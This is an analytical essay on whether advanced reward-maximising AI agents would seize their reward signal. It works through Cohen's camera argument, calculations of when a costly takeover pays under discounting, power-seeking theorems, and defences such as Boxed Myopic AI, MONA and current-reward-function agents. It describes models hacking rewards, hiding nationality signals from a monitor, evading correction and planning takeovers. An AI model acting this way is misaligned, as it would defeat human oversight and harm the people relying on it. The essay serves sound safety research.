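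The agent could still come into conflict with people long before that point. People are a much more immediate danger to the camera than comets, since they could cut the power, take the camera back or build a rival AI. An agent trying to reduce its risk to one in a million would have to deal with them early. So the argument better supports the claim that people would lose control than the claim that they would starve. Whether the agent left them enough energy to live on would depend on how much safer it could make the camera by using that energy itself.

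In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to mathematical results used to argue that agents with many different goals would seek power. The magic-box argument does not depend on such a general result, because it concerns only an agent whose goal is to keep a 1 in front of a camera for as long as possible.

An agent certain of the box hypothesis might seek power too, to make sure nothing spoils the world. Cohen accepts this, but points out that a higher number on the magic box means a better world by definition. In his more realistic version, a person types in how satisfied they are. An agent that believes reward depends on the person's satisfaction has a reason not to take over, because a takeover would upset the person. But if the agent believes reward depends on what someone types, the person's feelings matter only while that person controls the keyboard.

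People might use other AIs to guard against such an agent. Cohen expects this to fail if the guards also satisfy the first four assumptions. A more advanced agent could offer to run a program that would take over the world and secure maximum reward for itself and the guards, who would have no reason to refuse. Agents of equal strength could also cooperate, since a single comet defence would protect all their rewards.

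People could instead reward one AI for thwarting another. Cohen compares this to two players shooting basketballs at a hoop from opposite sides, where people are safe only if the balls collide above the hoop every time. Switching off the original agent might not help either, because it could already have launched a second program to protect its reward.

The offer would tempt only guards that want reward. An AI that imitates people wouldn't necessarily accept it. Cohen and Hutter argue in other work that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction.

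### Where Cohen expects the assumptions to fail

Cohen does not think that every advanced agent would satisfy all six assumptions. His clearest exception is an agent that has only ever seen chess boards and played chess. For this agent, the box hypothesis becomes "the world is a chess board, and reward comes from winning". The camera hypothesis becomes "the world is a planet containing a computer that simulates chess games, and reward comes from the memory cell that records who won". The second hypothesis is so much more complicated that the agent may never consider it, in which case Assumption 3 is false. Even if the agent did consider it, it could hardly test it by making chess moves.

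Engineers can do useful work with agents in small artificial worlds like this one. Cohen mentions AlphaTensor, a program that searches a limited set of possibilities for faster ways to multiply matrices. But he expected very advanced agents to be better than people at spotting which small problems are worth solving, so people would have little reason to confine them to one. He also expected developers to build agents on top of ready-made models of the world, which would make the camera hypothesis easier to form. Many of today's agents run on language models, whose training text includes a lot about computers and cameras.

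Physical containment could make Assumption 5 false. Cohen has designed a system in which an agent and its human operator share a sealed room. The agent can only display text to the operator, and it maximises only the rewards it receives before the door opens. Tripwires end the session if anything threatens the seal. The agent might still flatter or deceive the operator to get a better rating, but it would gain nothing from a plan that brought reward only after the operator had left. Cohen thinks one could argue on theoretical grounds that such an agent cannot take control of its reward process. But he calls the arrangement "a bit of an ordeal to set up properly" and does not expect it to become common unless the law requires it.

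An agent could also be too cautious to run the test. Cohen has designed one that judges each plan by the worst result predicted by any hypothesis it finds plausible. If it considers enough hypotheses, at least one will predict that a new kind of action ends badly, so the agent avoids untried actions. When every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor for help. This agent does not satisfy Assumption 2. Short horizons, which Cohen regards as a remedy, cast doubt on Assumption 4 rather than Assumption 2.

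The essay also admits a gap in the original paper, which assumed that a test would be cheap but did not separately assume that it would be possible. Suppose the agent stops receiving rewards, knows this, and tries to maximise the reward it would have received. Holding up a sheet of paper now tells it nothing. If it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 0.1, it can only maximise a weighted average:

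0.1 × (number the camera sees) + 0.9 × (number on the box).

A piece of paper can keep the camera's number at 1 without affecting the box, so a capable agent would try both to guard the paper and to improve the world. Cohen finds this approach promising, but he expects few developers to give up an agent's ability to keep learning from reward unless they have a good reason.

### The estimate of at least 39%

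Cohen wrote the essay for a prize offered by the Future Fund, a grant-making organisation. The prize question was how likely an AI-caused existential catastrophe is if developers build artificial general intelligence by 2070. He listed the ways humanity might survive and gave each one a probability he considered generous.

| Way to survive | Probability |
|---|---|
| Governments ban dangerous agents everywhere that matters and enforce the ban | 20% |
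| One group, or a few, stops everyone else using weapons, spyware or less advanced AI | 15% |
| One group, or a few, stops everyone else using a very advanced AI that breaks one of the six assumptions | 13% |
| Fewer than ten developers ever run such agents without taking care to avoid the assumptions | 3% |
| Many careless developers run such agents, but every agent happens to break an assumption | 10% |
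| Total | 61% |

This leaves 39% for catastrophe. Adding the probabilities assumes that no two ways of surviving can happen together. Any overlap would make the chance of survival lower than 61%, which is why Cohen writes "at least". He has since argued publicly for the ban in the first row. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They argued that testing such agents would probably not reveal the danger.

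The addition is correct, but the numbers are Cohen's own judgements. The 10% for agents that happen to break an assumption is the most relevant to the argument about reward. It is low partly because a single agent that satisfies all six assumptions could be enough to cause disaster. For example, Cohen gives a 25% chance that Assumption 3 fails for at least 35% of these agents, but only a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90% of them.

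The 10% is reasonable only if those failures are close to independent accidents. If training by reward generally produces agents that do not aim at reward, the argument will fail for nearly all of them for the same reason. Someone who gave this possibility a probability of 49% would get a total of 100%, and Cohen's method would no longer give any minimum risk of catastrophe. He says that other dangers would remain.

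### The monk who knows about narcotics

In the discussion of Cohen's essay, one reader gave a reason to think many agents would escape in this way. A monk may know that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation, but he may turn them down because he also knows they would change what he cares about. Hibbard makes the same point about himself in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He can predict that becoming a methamphetamine addict would stop him from valuing his health and his relationship with his wife, and he counts this as a bad outcome because he values them now.

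The monk satisfies Premise 2, because he knows what would produce the reward, but he does not satisfy Premise 3. The reader objects that under Assumption 1 the agent has the monk's knowledge, but the assumption leaves open whether it would act on that knowledge as an addict would.

In the interview, Cohen says that an agent that "just wants to win at chess" is the same as an agent convinced that reward comes only from winning at chess. On this view, such an agent is an exception to Assumption 3. The description suits the chess agent, which does not know that a computer is scoring its games, but not the monk, who has no false or stubborn beliefs about narcotics and can predict the drug's effects as well as an addict can. Cohen expects Assumption 3 to hold because dismissing reasonable hypotheses makes an agent less competent, but the monk has not dismissed any.

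Cohen replied to the reader that an agent's deeper motives do not matter here. If an agent uses its observed rewards to work out what counts as success, and then pursues success, it is optimising reward whatever its reasons. Cohen compared this to predicting what would happen if Edward Snowden, who leaked secret US intelligence documents, tried to enter the White House. We don't need to know why Snowden went there to predict that he would probably go to jail.

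This answer works only where different motives lead to the same action. Someone who wants to win a video game and someone who wants to see a high number on the screen will both study how the scoring works, but only the second has a reason to tape a higher number over the display. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that game players don't generally want points they got by cheating. Taping over the display is like holding paper in front of the camera, so the agent's motive matters in the case the argument is about.

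Cohen's better reply in the essay is that human beings are a poor guide to agents that learn only from reward. People have inborn desires, such as the attraction many feel towards others before any romantic experience. Reward did not create all of our aims, so it is unsurprising that we do not pursue it at all costs. The monk may be able to refuse narcotics only because he was born with other desires.

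But this reply also weakens some of the best-known illustrations of the argument. Cohen told British MPs that a dog trained with treats will help itself once it finds the treat cupboard, as The Independent reported in *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction, MPs told*. Bengio and colleagues describe a bear cub that does tricks for fish and then, as a full-grown grizzly, takes the fish from its trainer's hands. Dogs and bears want food before anyone trains them. The examples therefore already include Premise 3 and cannot show that training would make an agent want its reward.

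The magic-box agent cannot refuse as the monk does, because it can learn what to aim for only from its rewards. An agent that had come to care about the state of the world could run the paper test, learn that reward follows the camera, and put the paper down. Cohen doubts that such an agent could do well at unfamiliar tasks, because he thinks success at them requires aiming at reward. The magic-box example cannot show whether he is right, because his claim is about what training produces.

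## An agent weighing a costly takeover: what the discount factor decides

Suppose an agent aims at its reward signal, knows where the signal comes from and has found a way to seize the source. Premises 1 to 4 then hold, but the agent may still keep working instead. Ring and Orseau's agent gives up nothing by using its delusion box, whereas a real takeover takes time and may fail. Whether an agent attempts one anyway depends on how patient it is, which is the subject of Premise 5.

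### When a takeover is worth the lost reward

Suppose the agent's task gives it a reward of 0.5 at every step forever, for a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − γ). To seize the reward process, the agent must first go n steps without reward. The attempt succeeds with probability p, and the agent then receives 1 at every step. If the attempt fails, people switch the agent off and it receives 0 from then on.

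A stream of 1s is worth 1/(1 − γ) when it begins. This one begins n steps late and only with probability p, so the attempt is worth pγⁿ/(1 − γ). Both values contain the factor 1/(1 − γ), which cancels, so the takeover pays only if

pγⁿ > 0.5.

The table gives the longest preparation that still pays.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Longest n if success is certain | Longest n if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
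| 0.9 | 10 steps | 6 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 68 | 18 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 692 | 182 |

If p is 0.5 or less, the takeover is never worthwhile, however patient the agent is, because γⁿ cannot exceed 1. An agent that is confident of success will give up a little over two thirds of its effective horizon.

To tell how far ahead in real time a discount factor makes an agent look, we need to know how long each step lasts. A robot that issues ten motor commands a second takes just over a minute to complete 692 steps, while an agent that makes one decision a day takes almost two years.

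The 0.5 on the right-hand side is the reward per step for honest work. If that reward were 0.9, an agent with γ = 0.999 would spend at most 105 steps on a takeover that was certain to succeed, and it would refuse any attempt with a 10% chance of failure. Rewarding honest work well therefore makes a reward maximiser safer. But the reward is meant to separate good work from bad, and it does little to separate them if it is always near the maximum.

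The calculation also assumes that an agent that fails never returns to work. If people instead sent it back to work for a reward of 0.5 per step, the condition for attempting a takeover would become γⁿ(1 + p) > 1. An agent with γ = 0.999 would then spend up to 95 steps on an attempt with only a 10% chance of success.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the agent earns nothing while it prepares. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that hides its intentions until it has a workable plan, and such an agent would keep doing its job and earning reward. If it loses no reward by preparing, the first n steps are worth the same whether or not it plans a takeover, and the condition becomes p > 0.5 for every discount factor above zero. The discount factor matters again if preparing reduces the agent's reward even slightly. With a reduction from 0.5 to 0.49 per step, the agent will prepare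 for up to 37 steps at γ = 0.9 and up to 3,929 at γ = 0.999.

A patient agent also has more reason to wait for better odds. Suppose it could attempt the takeover now with a 0.6 chance of success, or keep working until the chance rises to 0.9. At γ = 0.9 it is worth waiting up to 13 steps, and at γ = 0.999 up to 1,385. A long record of good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence that a patient agent won't attempt a takeover than that an impatient one won't.

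### What more security is worth

Bostrom and Cohen expect the agent to go on fortifying its position after it has won. We can put a price on that too. Suppose that at every step the agent has a chance h of losing its reward for ever. A reward k steps ahead then arrives with probability (1 − h)ᵏ, so the whole stream is worth

1/(1 − γ(1 − h)).

The values below are for h = 0.001. The last column gives the largest one-off risk of total loss that the agent would accept in exchange for perfect safety afterwards.

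| Discount factor | Value with the risk | Value without it | Largest acceptable gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.91 | 10 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 91 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |

For perfect safety, the agent with γ = 0.9 would give up at most 0.09 units of reward, less than it earns in a single step, while the agent with γ = 0.999 would give up 500. An agent that discounts by γ behaves as if it had a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step and did not care what happened afterwards. This interpretation, which Lattimore and Hutter (2013) mention in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, explains the difference. At γ = 0.9 the imaginary danger is 10%, so a real danger of 0.1% hardly matters. At γ = 0.999 the two dangers are the same size, so removing the real one doubles the value of the future.

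As γ approaches 1, the value with the risk approaches 1,000 while the value without it grows without limit. "At all costs" literally requires the agent to accept almost any loss for safety, and it would do so only in that limit.

Each further reduction in risk is also worth less. In Cohen's example, an agent cuts its risk from one in a million to one in ten million. If those are risks per step, the reduction is worth about 0.9 units of reward at γ = 0.999 and about 0.009 at γ = 0.99. Discounting also reduces the value of averting distant dangers. For the agent with γ = 0.999, averting a comet due in 10,000 steps is worth 0.05 units.

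These sums limit how much reward the agent would sacrifice, but not necessarily how much it would build. Once it controls the signal, it can keep its reward at 1 while its machines dig bunkers and build power stations. If this work neither reduces the reward nor adds danger, any improvement in the agent's chance of keeping the reward is a gain at any discount factor above zero. Discounting therefore weakens Bostrom's argument for endless expansion only where expansion is risky or interrupts the reward.

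### The discount used in training

The γ in these sums is the agent's own discount factor. It may differ from the γ that engineers choose for the learning algorithm, so the engineers' γ may not show how patient the agent is.

In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) writes that researchers adopted a fixed discount factor, γ, for practical reasons, and that nobody had established that it suits general-purpose use. Researchers commonly set γ to 1 for tasks that end. During training, γ determines how strongly a later reward reinforces an earlier action. The trained network need not contain γ or any calculation that uses it, just as it need not contain the reward.

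A low discount factor in training does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. If the household robot trains with γ = 0 but the person presses the button for every step that brings it closer to a distant piece of rubbish, the robot will learn to make long trips. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on deliberately short-sighted training, points out that language models learn to predict one word fragment at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. Training with γ = 1 also does not prove that a model is endlessly patient, since it may care about nothing after the episode in which it earns its reward.

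An agent's patience may also vary. Pitis starts from seven axioms of rational planning and derives a discount factor that can depend on the situation and the action. It can even exceed 1 for a while, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. Such an agent could be impatient about its daily work but patient about the security of its reward.

### Agents whose plans change

The takeover calculation assumes that an agent which decides today on a 68-step plan will still want to finish it tomorrow. This is true if the agent discounts by a constant γ, because the weight of every future reward grows by the same factor with each step, so the ranking of plans stays the same. Lattimore and Hutter prove more generally that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if the weights it gives to future dates at any later time are a rescaled copy of its original weights for those dates.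 If the weight depends only on how far off a reward is, only discounting by a constant γ meets this condition.

An agent that counts the next few steps equally and ignores everything after them can postpone a reward for ever. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can collect a single prize at any time, and the prize grows the longer it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. If the agent considers only the current step and the next, it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and waits. It then compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again, and it continues this way for ever and receives nothing. An agent with γ = 0.9 would wait two steps and take the 3/4. Ring and Orseau's reward agent also used a fixed window, so it could postpone a costly takeover for ever if one more step of preparation always looked worthwhile.

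People often discount hyperbolically, which means the weight they give a reward falls quickly at first and more slowly as the delay grows. Suppose an agent uses the weight 1/(1 + days of delay), and a takeover would lose it 1 unit of reward on the day it begins and gain it 3 units five days later. Twenty days beforehand, the discounted loss is 1/21, or about 0.05, and the discounted gain is 3/26, or about 0.12, so the agent plans to go ahead. On the day itself, the loss is 1 and the discounted gain is 3/6, or 0.5, so the agent backs out.

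This would be poor protection, because an agent that can predict its own change of mind may commit itself in advance. Lattimore and Hutter compare this to a recovering alcoholic who pours the drink away in the morning, knowing that it will be harder to resist in the evening. The AI could start a separate program today that will carry out the takeover even if the AI later changes its mind.

Some discounting rules that do keep plans stable make the agent more far-sighted as it ages. One such rule gives a reward at time t a weight of 1/t². The weights from time t onwards sum to roughly 1/t, so an agent of age t will give up reward for up to about t steps to complete a takeover that is certain to succeed. That limit is about ten steps at age 10 and about a thousand at age 1,000. The agent's preferences have not changed, since it would have approved of the later takeover from the start. Engineers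 who tested its patience when it was new would underestimate how long a takeover it would accept later.

### The power-seeking theorems

The takeover calculation concerns an agent with one known goal, whereas Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* whether the best policy would seek power under most goals. They worked with environments that have a finite number of states, where a reward function gives each state a number. Their theorems define "most" by taking any reward function, shuffling its numbers among the states in every possible way, and counting the shuffles that favour each action.

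Suppose an agent can stay forever in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off. With γ = 1, the rewards it collects on the way don't affect its long-run average, so it heads for the state with the highest reward. If the ten rewards all differ, "switched off" has the highest in one tenth of the possible ways to assign them to the states, and the best policy avoids shutdown in the other nine tenths. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the next state's reward, so a path that leads on to thousands of options has no advantage over a path that leads to one.

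Turner and colleagues prove the shutdown result for γ = 1. They also prove a result for every γ, but it requires the options behind one action to include an exact copy of all the options behind the other, with the same timing. They acknowledge that few environments have this symmetry. For γ just below 1 they prove something weaker. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over reward functions, and show that it changes smoothly as γ approaches 1. An action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 therefore also does so when γ is close enough to 1. The best policy may not take that action, however, and they give an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. They only conjecture that, for γ near 1, the best policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

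The clearest result thus applies when γ = 1, where delay does not reduce the value of a reward. In the takeover sum, γⁿ is then 1 however long the preparation takes, and only the odds of success remain. We can learn little from the theorems about an agent that would accept 692 steps but not 693.

Turner (2022) drew a much stronger conclusion in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, which includes these results. He wrote that an agent "would very probably resist correction", since most goals it could have conflict with ours. He also predicted that most goals that can be written down formally would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world.

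Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems cannot support predictions of this kind. Predicting catastrophe requires the claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A proof that the best policy avoids being switched off does not show how much harm an agent would do to stay on.

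His cleverest objection replaces the "switched off" state with Dreamland, a large set of states that the agent can move among but never leave. In each of them it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If one accepts this, people could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. Alternatively, one could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another. But then the number of states doesn't predict what the agent would do, and the original argument about shutdown loses its support too.

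Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much from shuffled rewards about the agents people will build. Most ways of shuffling a person's values would make that person a criminal, but few people came close to having those values. Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They wrote that designers usually try to choose a good reward function and that some shuffles may be more likely than others, but they thought it might still be hard to find rewards that do not favour harmful power-seeking.

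I think the Dreamland objection is decisive against predicting behaviour by counting states. The objection about shuffled values depends on training to steer agents well away from the bad shuffles. Neither objection helps with a true reward maximiser. By Premise 3, it has no scruples about robbing banks, and it would enter Dreamland only if counting sheep there brought more reward than a takeover.

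### A short horizon by construction: Boxed Myopic AI

If patience makes a takeover worthwhile, engineers could try to build agents without it. Setting γ close to 0 is a crude way to do this, since the household robot would then not cross the room for a piece of rubbish. Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI), the sealed-room system that Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) describe in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, keeps the agent patient within a session but indifferent to everything afterwards.

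BoMAI adds up its rewards over a session of m steps, a fixed number, without discounting. If the door opens early, the remaining steps give a reward of 0. Honest work at 0.5 per step earns 0.5m over the session, and a takeover outside the room would come too late to add anything. But if manipulating the operator inside the room takes n steps and is certain to earn 1 per step from then on, it earns m − n, which is more than honest work earns whenever n is less than half of m.

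Cohen and colleagues themselves point out a gap in this reasoning. The session's rewards are stored in computer memory, which someone could alter later. BoMAI might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the memory ends up holding. It could then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would eventually rewrite the memory. As with the magic box, experience would not refute this belief if nobody had ever tampered with the memory.

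To fix this, Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI favour models of the world that need little working memory during a session. A model in which the outside world stands still until the door opens needs less memory than one that tracks outside events. They assume that this holds for every sufficiently accurate model, and then prove that, with a heavy enough penalty on memory, BoMAI will very probably settle eventually on a model in which nothing outside can affect the session's rewards. Their evidence for the assumption is thin. In ten simulated environments on a public leaderboard, successful programs tended to use larger networks where the environment was larger.

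BoMAI also learns by handing some sessions over to a human mentor, less often over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and they expect it to earn far more. But nobody can run it, since it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. Both guarantees also hold only in the long run, so early on the agent may be capable and still have the wrong model.

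Even a working version of BoMAI would be awkward to use, because its operator could not count on a convincing answer being correct. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, consider this tolerable because people who discover a convincing mistake can try again in another session. They also discuss blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens to cause damage in the outside world unless it gets a high reward. They reply that BoMAI can reach the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing.

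### Short-sighted training: MONA

BoMAI plans by calculation, so its designers can write its horizon into the formula. Farquhar and colleagues start from trained networks, where the engineers control only the training. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, reinforces each action according to the reward for that action alone, which is equivalent to γ = 0. To keep the agent useful, an overseer estimates how much each action will help later, and this estimate becomes part of the immediate reward. The foresight comes from the overseer's judgement, so the agent gains nothing in training from setting up a trick that brings reward several steps later.

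The most relevant experiment uses a small grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. Pushing a block into the hole earns 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. The camera ends the task once it sees a block go in, so the agent should earn the reward only once. But the agent can tamper with the reward by pushing one block in front of the camera and then putting both blocks in the hole. The second reward offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra steps.

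Farquhar and colleagues computed the agent's policy with value iteration and varied how many steps ahead it optimised. With a horizon of one step and good approval, it put a single block in the hole. With longer horizons, it blocked the camera. The rewards for the blocks and the agent's access to the camera stayed the same throughout, so this is a very direct test of Premise 5, although only in a toy world. The short-sighted agent succeeded largely because the researchers calculated the overseer's approval from a policy that already did the task properly. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, they found a horizon at which it performed well and left the camera alone.

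The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on tasks with two steps. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned reward according to how many of those tests the program passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on tests that the researchers had kept back. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

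In the remaining experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approve or reject the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical finances, and the monitor caught almost none of this. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the model's score fell sharply. The score of the model trained with MONA barely changed, and it was about as high as a model could get without using nationality.

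The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers let a frozen copy of a model finish each task and used the result as the approval. The hidden signals came back, because the rewriting step again received more reward for sending them to the decision step. The overseer therefore has to judge a plan without seeing how it turns out.

MONA also doesn't prevent single-step tricks. The programming model could still write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, and a chatbot could still flatter its user. If one step is large enough to contain a whole takeover, a horizon of one step gives no protection. Engineers would have to keep the steps small, and Farquhar and colleagues expect this to become a severe constraint with very capable systems. The method also doesn't guarantee a short-sighted network. It removes a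 reason for training to produce long-term scheming, but a model could still get long-term aims from another source.

The same feature that makes MONA safer also makes it less useful. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played move 37, which experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer rating moves in advance would have marked it down, so MONA would probably never have found it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought people could still monitor and correct. They expect it to earn less measured reward than ordinary training almost by definition. In the programming experiment, a developer comparing systems by measured reward would have rejected MONA, even though it produced the better programs.

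## Agents that contain their reward function: rocks, diamonds and AlphaZero

MONA and Boxed Myopic AI remove the incentive for a takeover by shortening the agent's horizon. Engineers could instead keep the long horizon and change the quantity the agent maximises. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that can run their own reward function on any situation they imagine.

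An agent that knows its reward function can use it in two ways. It can apply the function to an imagined future to judge how good that future is, or it can treat the function as an object in the world that it could alter to get a higher number. Both uses satisfy Premise 2, but an agent that uses the function only to judge futures need not satisfy Premise 3. People who expect a clever agent to seize its reward often tacitly assume that it will know its reward function, and they treat that knowledge itself as the danger.

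### An agent that rewrites the rule and one that refuses

The standard illustration is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. At every step it receives a reward that depends on what is in a goal area. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* borrows a device from the puzzle game Baba Is You, in which words on the grid state some of the rules and the player can push the words around. The user wants diamonds, and the rules at first reward diamonds. But the grid has more rocks than diamonds, so an agent could get more reward by first pushing a word to make the rules reward rocks, and then collecting rocks.

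Suppose the grid has one diamond and three rocks, and γ = 0.9. The current reward function gives 1 per step for each diamond in the goal area and −1 for each rock. Pushing the word swaps these two values. The agent needs two steps to bring in the diamond, and four to push the word and bring in all three rocks. We can ignore any reward it gets on the way.

| Plan | Return the agent would receive | Return by the present function |
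|---|---|---|
| Leave the word alone and fetch the diamond | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Push the word and fetch the rocks | 3 × 0.656 × 10 = 19.7 | −19.7 |

A standard agent predicts the signal, so it uses the middle column and pushes the word. The other agent uses the last column. It knows just as well that pushing the word would bring a higher signal, but it asks what its present function makes of a goal area full of rocks, and it fetches the diamond. Everitt and his co-authors call this design current-reward-function optimisation. If Rₜ is the function in force at step t and sₜ is the state of the grid, the standard agent maximises

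R₁(s₁) + γR₂(s₂) + γ²R₃(s₃) + ...

while the current-function agent, choosing at step 1, maximises

R₁(s₁) + γR₁(s₂) + γ²R₁(s₃) + ...

The discount factor changes only the standard agent's decision. With γ = 0.5, the diamond is worth 0.5 and the rocks 0.375, so even the standard agent leaves the word alone, because the rocks take too long. The current-function agent leaves the word alone at every discount factor, and the more patient it is, the lower the value it assigns to the rocks.

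When Everitt and colleagues trained both kinds of agent on their grid, the standard agent soon learned to tamper and collected more reward. The current-function agent did not tamper and was much better at collecting diamonds. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea of judging futures by the current reward function to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing machines that could rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function, and had them judge simulated futures this way.

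### Why such an agent might resist correction

The current-function agent gains nothing from a higher signal, but if it can foresee the effect of swapping the words, it has a reason to stop people from touching them. After a swap, the agent would act on the new function and fetch rocks, which its present function scores at −19.7.

In the 2021 paper's version of the grid, this is a serious fault. The function starts out wrong, rewarding rocks, and corrects itself if the agent walks past the user. Two other tiles act as switches, which turn the reward for rocks or for diamonds from −1 to +1 and back. The best policy depends on the design:

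| Agent | What it does about its function | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both rewards to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Current-function, foreseeing that a new function will change its later actions | Avoids the user and the switches | Rocks |
| Current-function, planning as if it would keep its present aim | Neither avoids the user nor uses the switches | Diamonds |

The agent in the middle row does not satisfy Premise 3, yet it evades the people who want to correct it. A more capable version might fight them to protect its aim rather than its reward. This danger is separate from that of an agent pursuing reward at all costs, and a robot devoted to clean rooms poses it too.

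The agent in the last row accepts correction because it plans on a false assumption. It chooses each action as if it would also choose all later ones by its present function, so it expects to lose nothing if the function is changed. Designers would have to build in this mistake on purpose or pick a learning method that happens to produce it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, a common method, may do so naturally, while some variants of SARSA, a similar method, may produce agents that guard their function. They see guarding as useful for protecting a good function against accidents, and ignoring changes as useful when people need to repair a bad one.

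They also consider an agent that treats the user's feedback as evidence about which function the user intended. If it trusts the user, it goes to the user as soon as possible, because it can plan better once it knows the function. This agent welcomes correction without any false belief about its future. But it has a reason to get information faster than people may like, for instance by interrogating them by force. It also relies on its designers' account of how feedback relates to what the user wants, and if that account is wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction it should have accepted.

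### Tracing the incentives with arrows

Everitt and his co-authors find these incentives by drawing diagrams. Each action is a square, each reward the agent counts is a diamond shape, and everything else, such as the positions of the rocks or the reward function at a given step, is a circle. An arrow from one shape to another means the first can influence the second. To see whether an agent could gain reward by changing something, we look for a chain of arrows that runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward.

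In the standard agent's diagram, two kinds of chain lead from the action to the reward. One passes through the positions of the rocks and diamonds, which is how the user wants the agent to earn reward. The other passes through the later reward function, which is tampering. The current-function agent scores everything with a function that was already in place before it acted, so its diagram has no arrow from the later function to any reward it counts.

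A longer causal chain remains if the agent foresees changes to its reward function. Its current action influences the later reward function, which influences its later action. That later action moves the rocks, which affects the score under the present function. The agent therefore has a reason to keep the function as it is. The design that ignores future changes to the function removes this chain too.

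The method can show that an incentive is absent but not that one is present, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another, and in a particular case the effect could be zero. The proofs of absence also depend on the designers being right to leave out certain arrows. One assumption, for example, is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines could read the function, the agent might gain by changing it to convince them that it would cooperate. Everitt and colleagues say that many real settings would not fully meet their assumptions.

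### Fooling the function instead of changing it

An agent that never touches its reward function can still feed it false information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. They call this input tampering, as opposed to function tampering.

Another version of the grid shows the difference. The agent and its reward function receive only the view from the agent's camera, which covers four tiles. The function gives reward for each diamond that appears in the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to this view by visiting a certain tile, as if taping a picture to the lens, and the fake stays in view wherever the agent goes. The agent gets the most reward by covering the whole view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

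Judging outcomes by the present reward function gives no protection here. If that function takes camera images as its input, covering the lens with the right pictures still earns the maximum score. Cohen makes this objection in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He expects a very capable agent that uses its current function to create other agents, which would gain power and ensure that it received the observations its function scored highest.

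Cohen gives a simpler case, in which each observation pairs a camera image with the reward number and the agent's built-in function just reads out the number. This agent contains its reward function, never rewrites it and judges every future by the present version. It is also an ordinary reward maximiser, with the same reason as any other to seize whatever supplies the number. So an agent can satisfy Premise 3 while using its function only to judge futures, and whether it does depends on the function's input.

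He also calls function tampering a "phantom" problem for agents that plan with a model of the world. If designers give an agent its reward function, it doesn't need to model that function as something its actions could change, and it won't try to change what it doesn't model. His view is close to that of Everitt and his co-authors, who recommend designing agents to score imagined futures with a function they already hold. But an agent that understood computers might well notice the file containing its function. It would leave the file alone only because changing it would not raise its score under the function it already holds.

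### Judging by beliefs about the world

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes to prevent input tampering by applying the function to what the agent believes about the world instead of to what its camera shows. Hibbard offered this as an answer to Ring and Orseau's delusion box. The agent would first learn a model of its environment from experience, and then compute how good things are from the state of the model. Hibbard uses his dogs as an example. He cannot see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he counts them as reasonably happy. Watching a film gives him false observations but does not change what he believes about the dogs.

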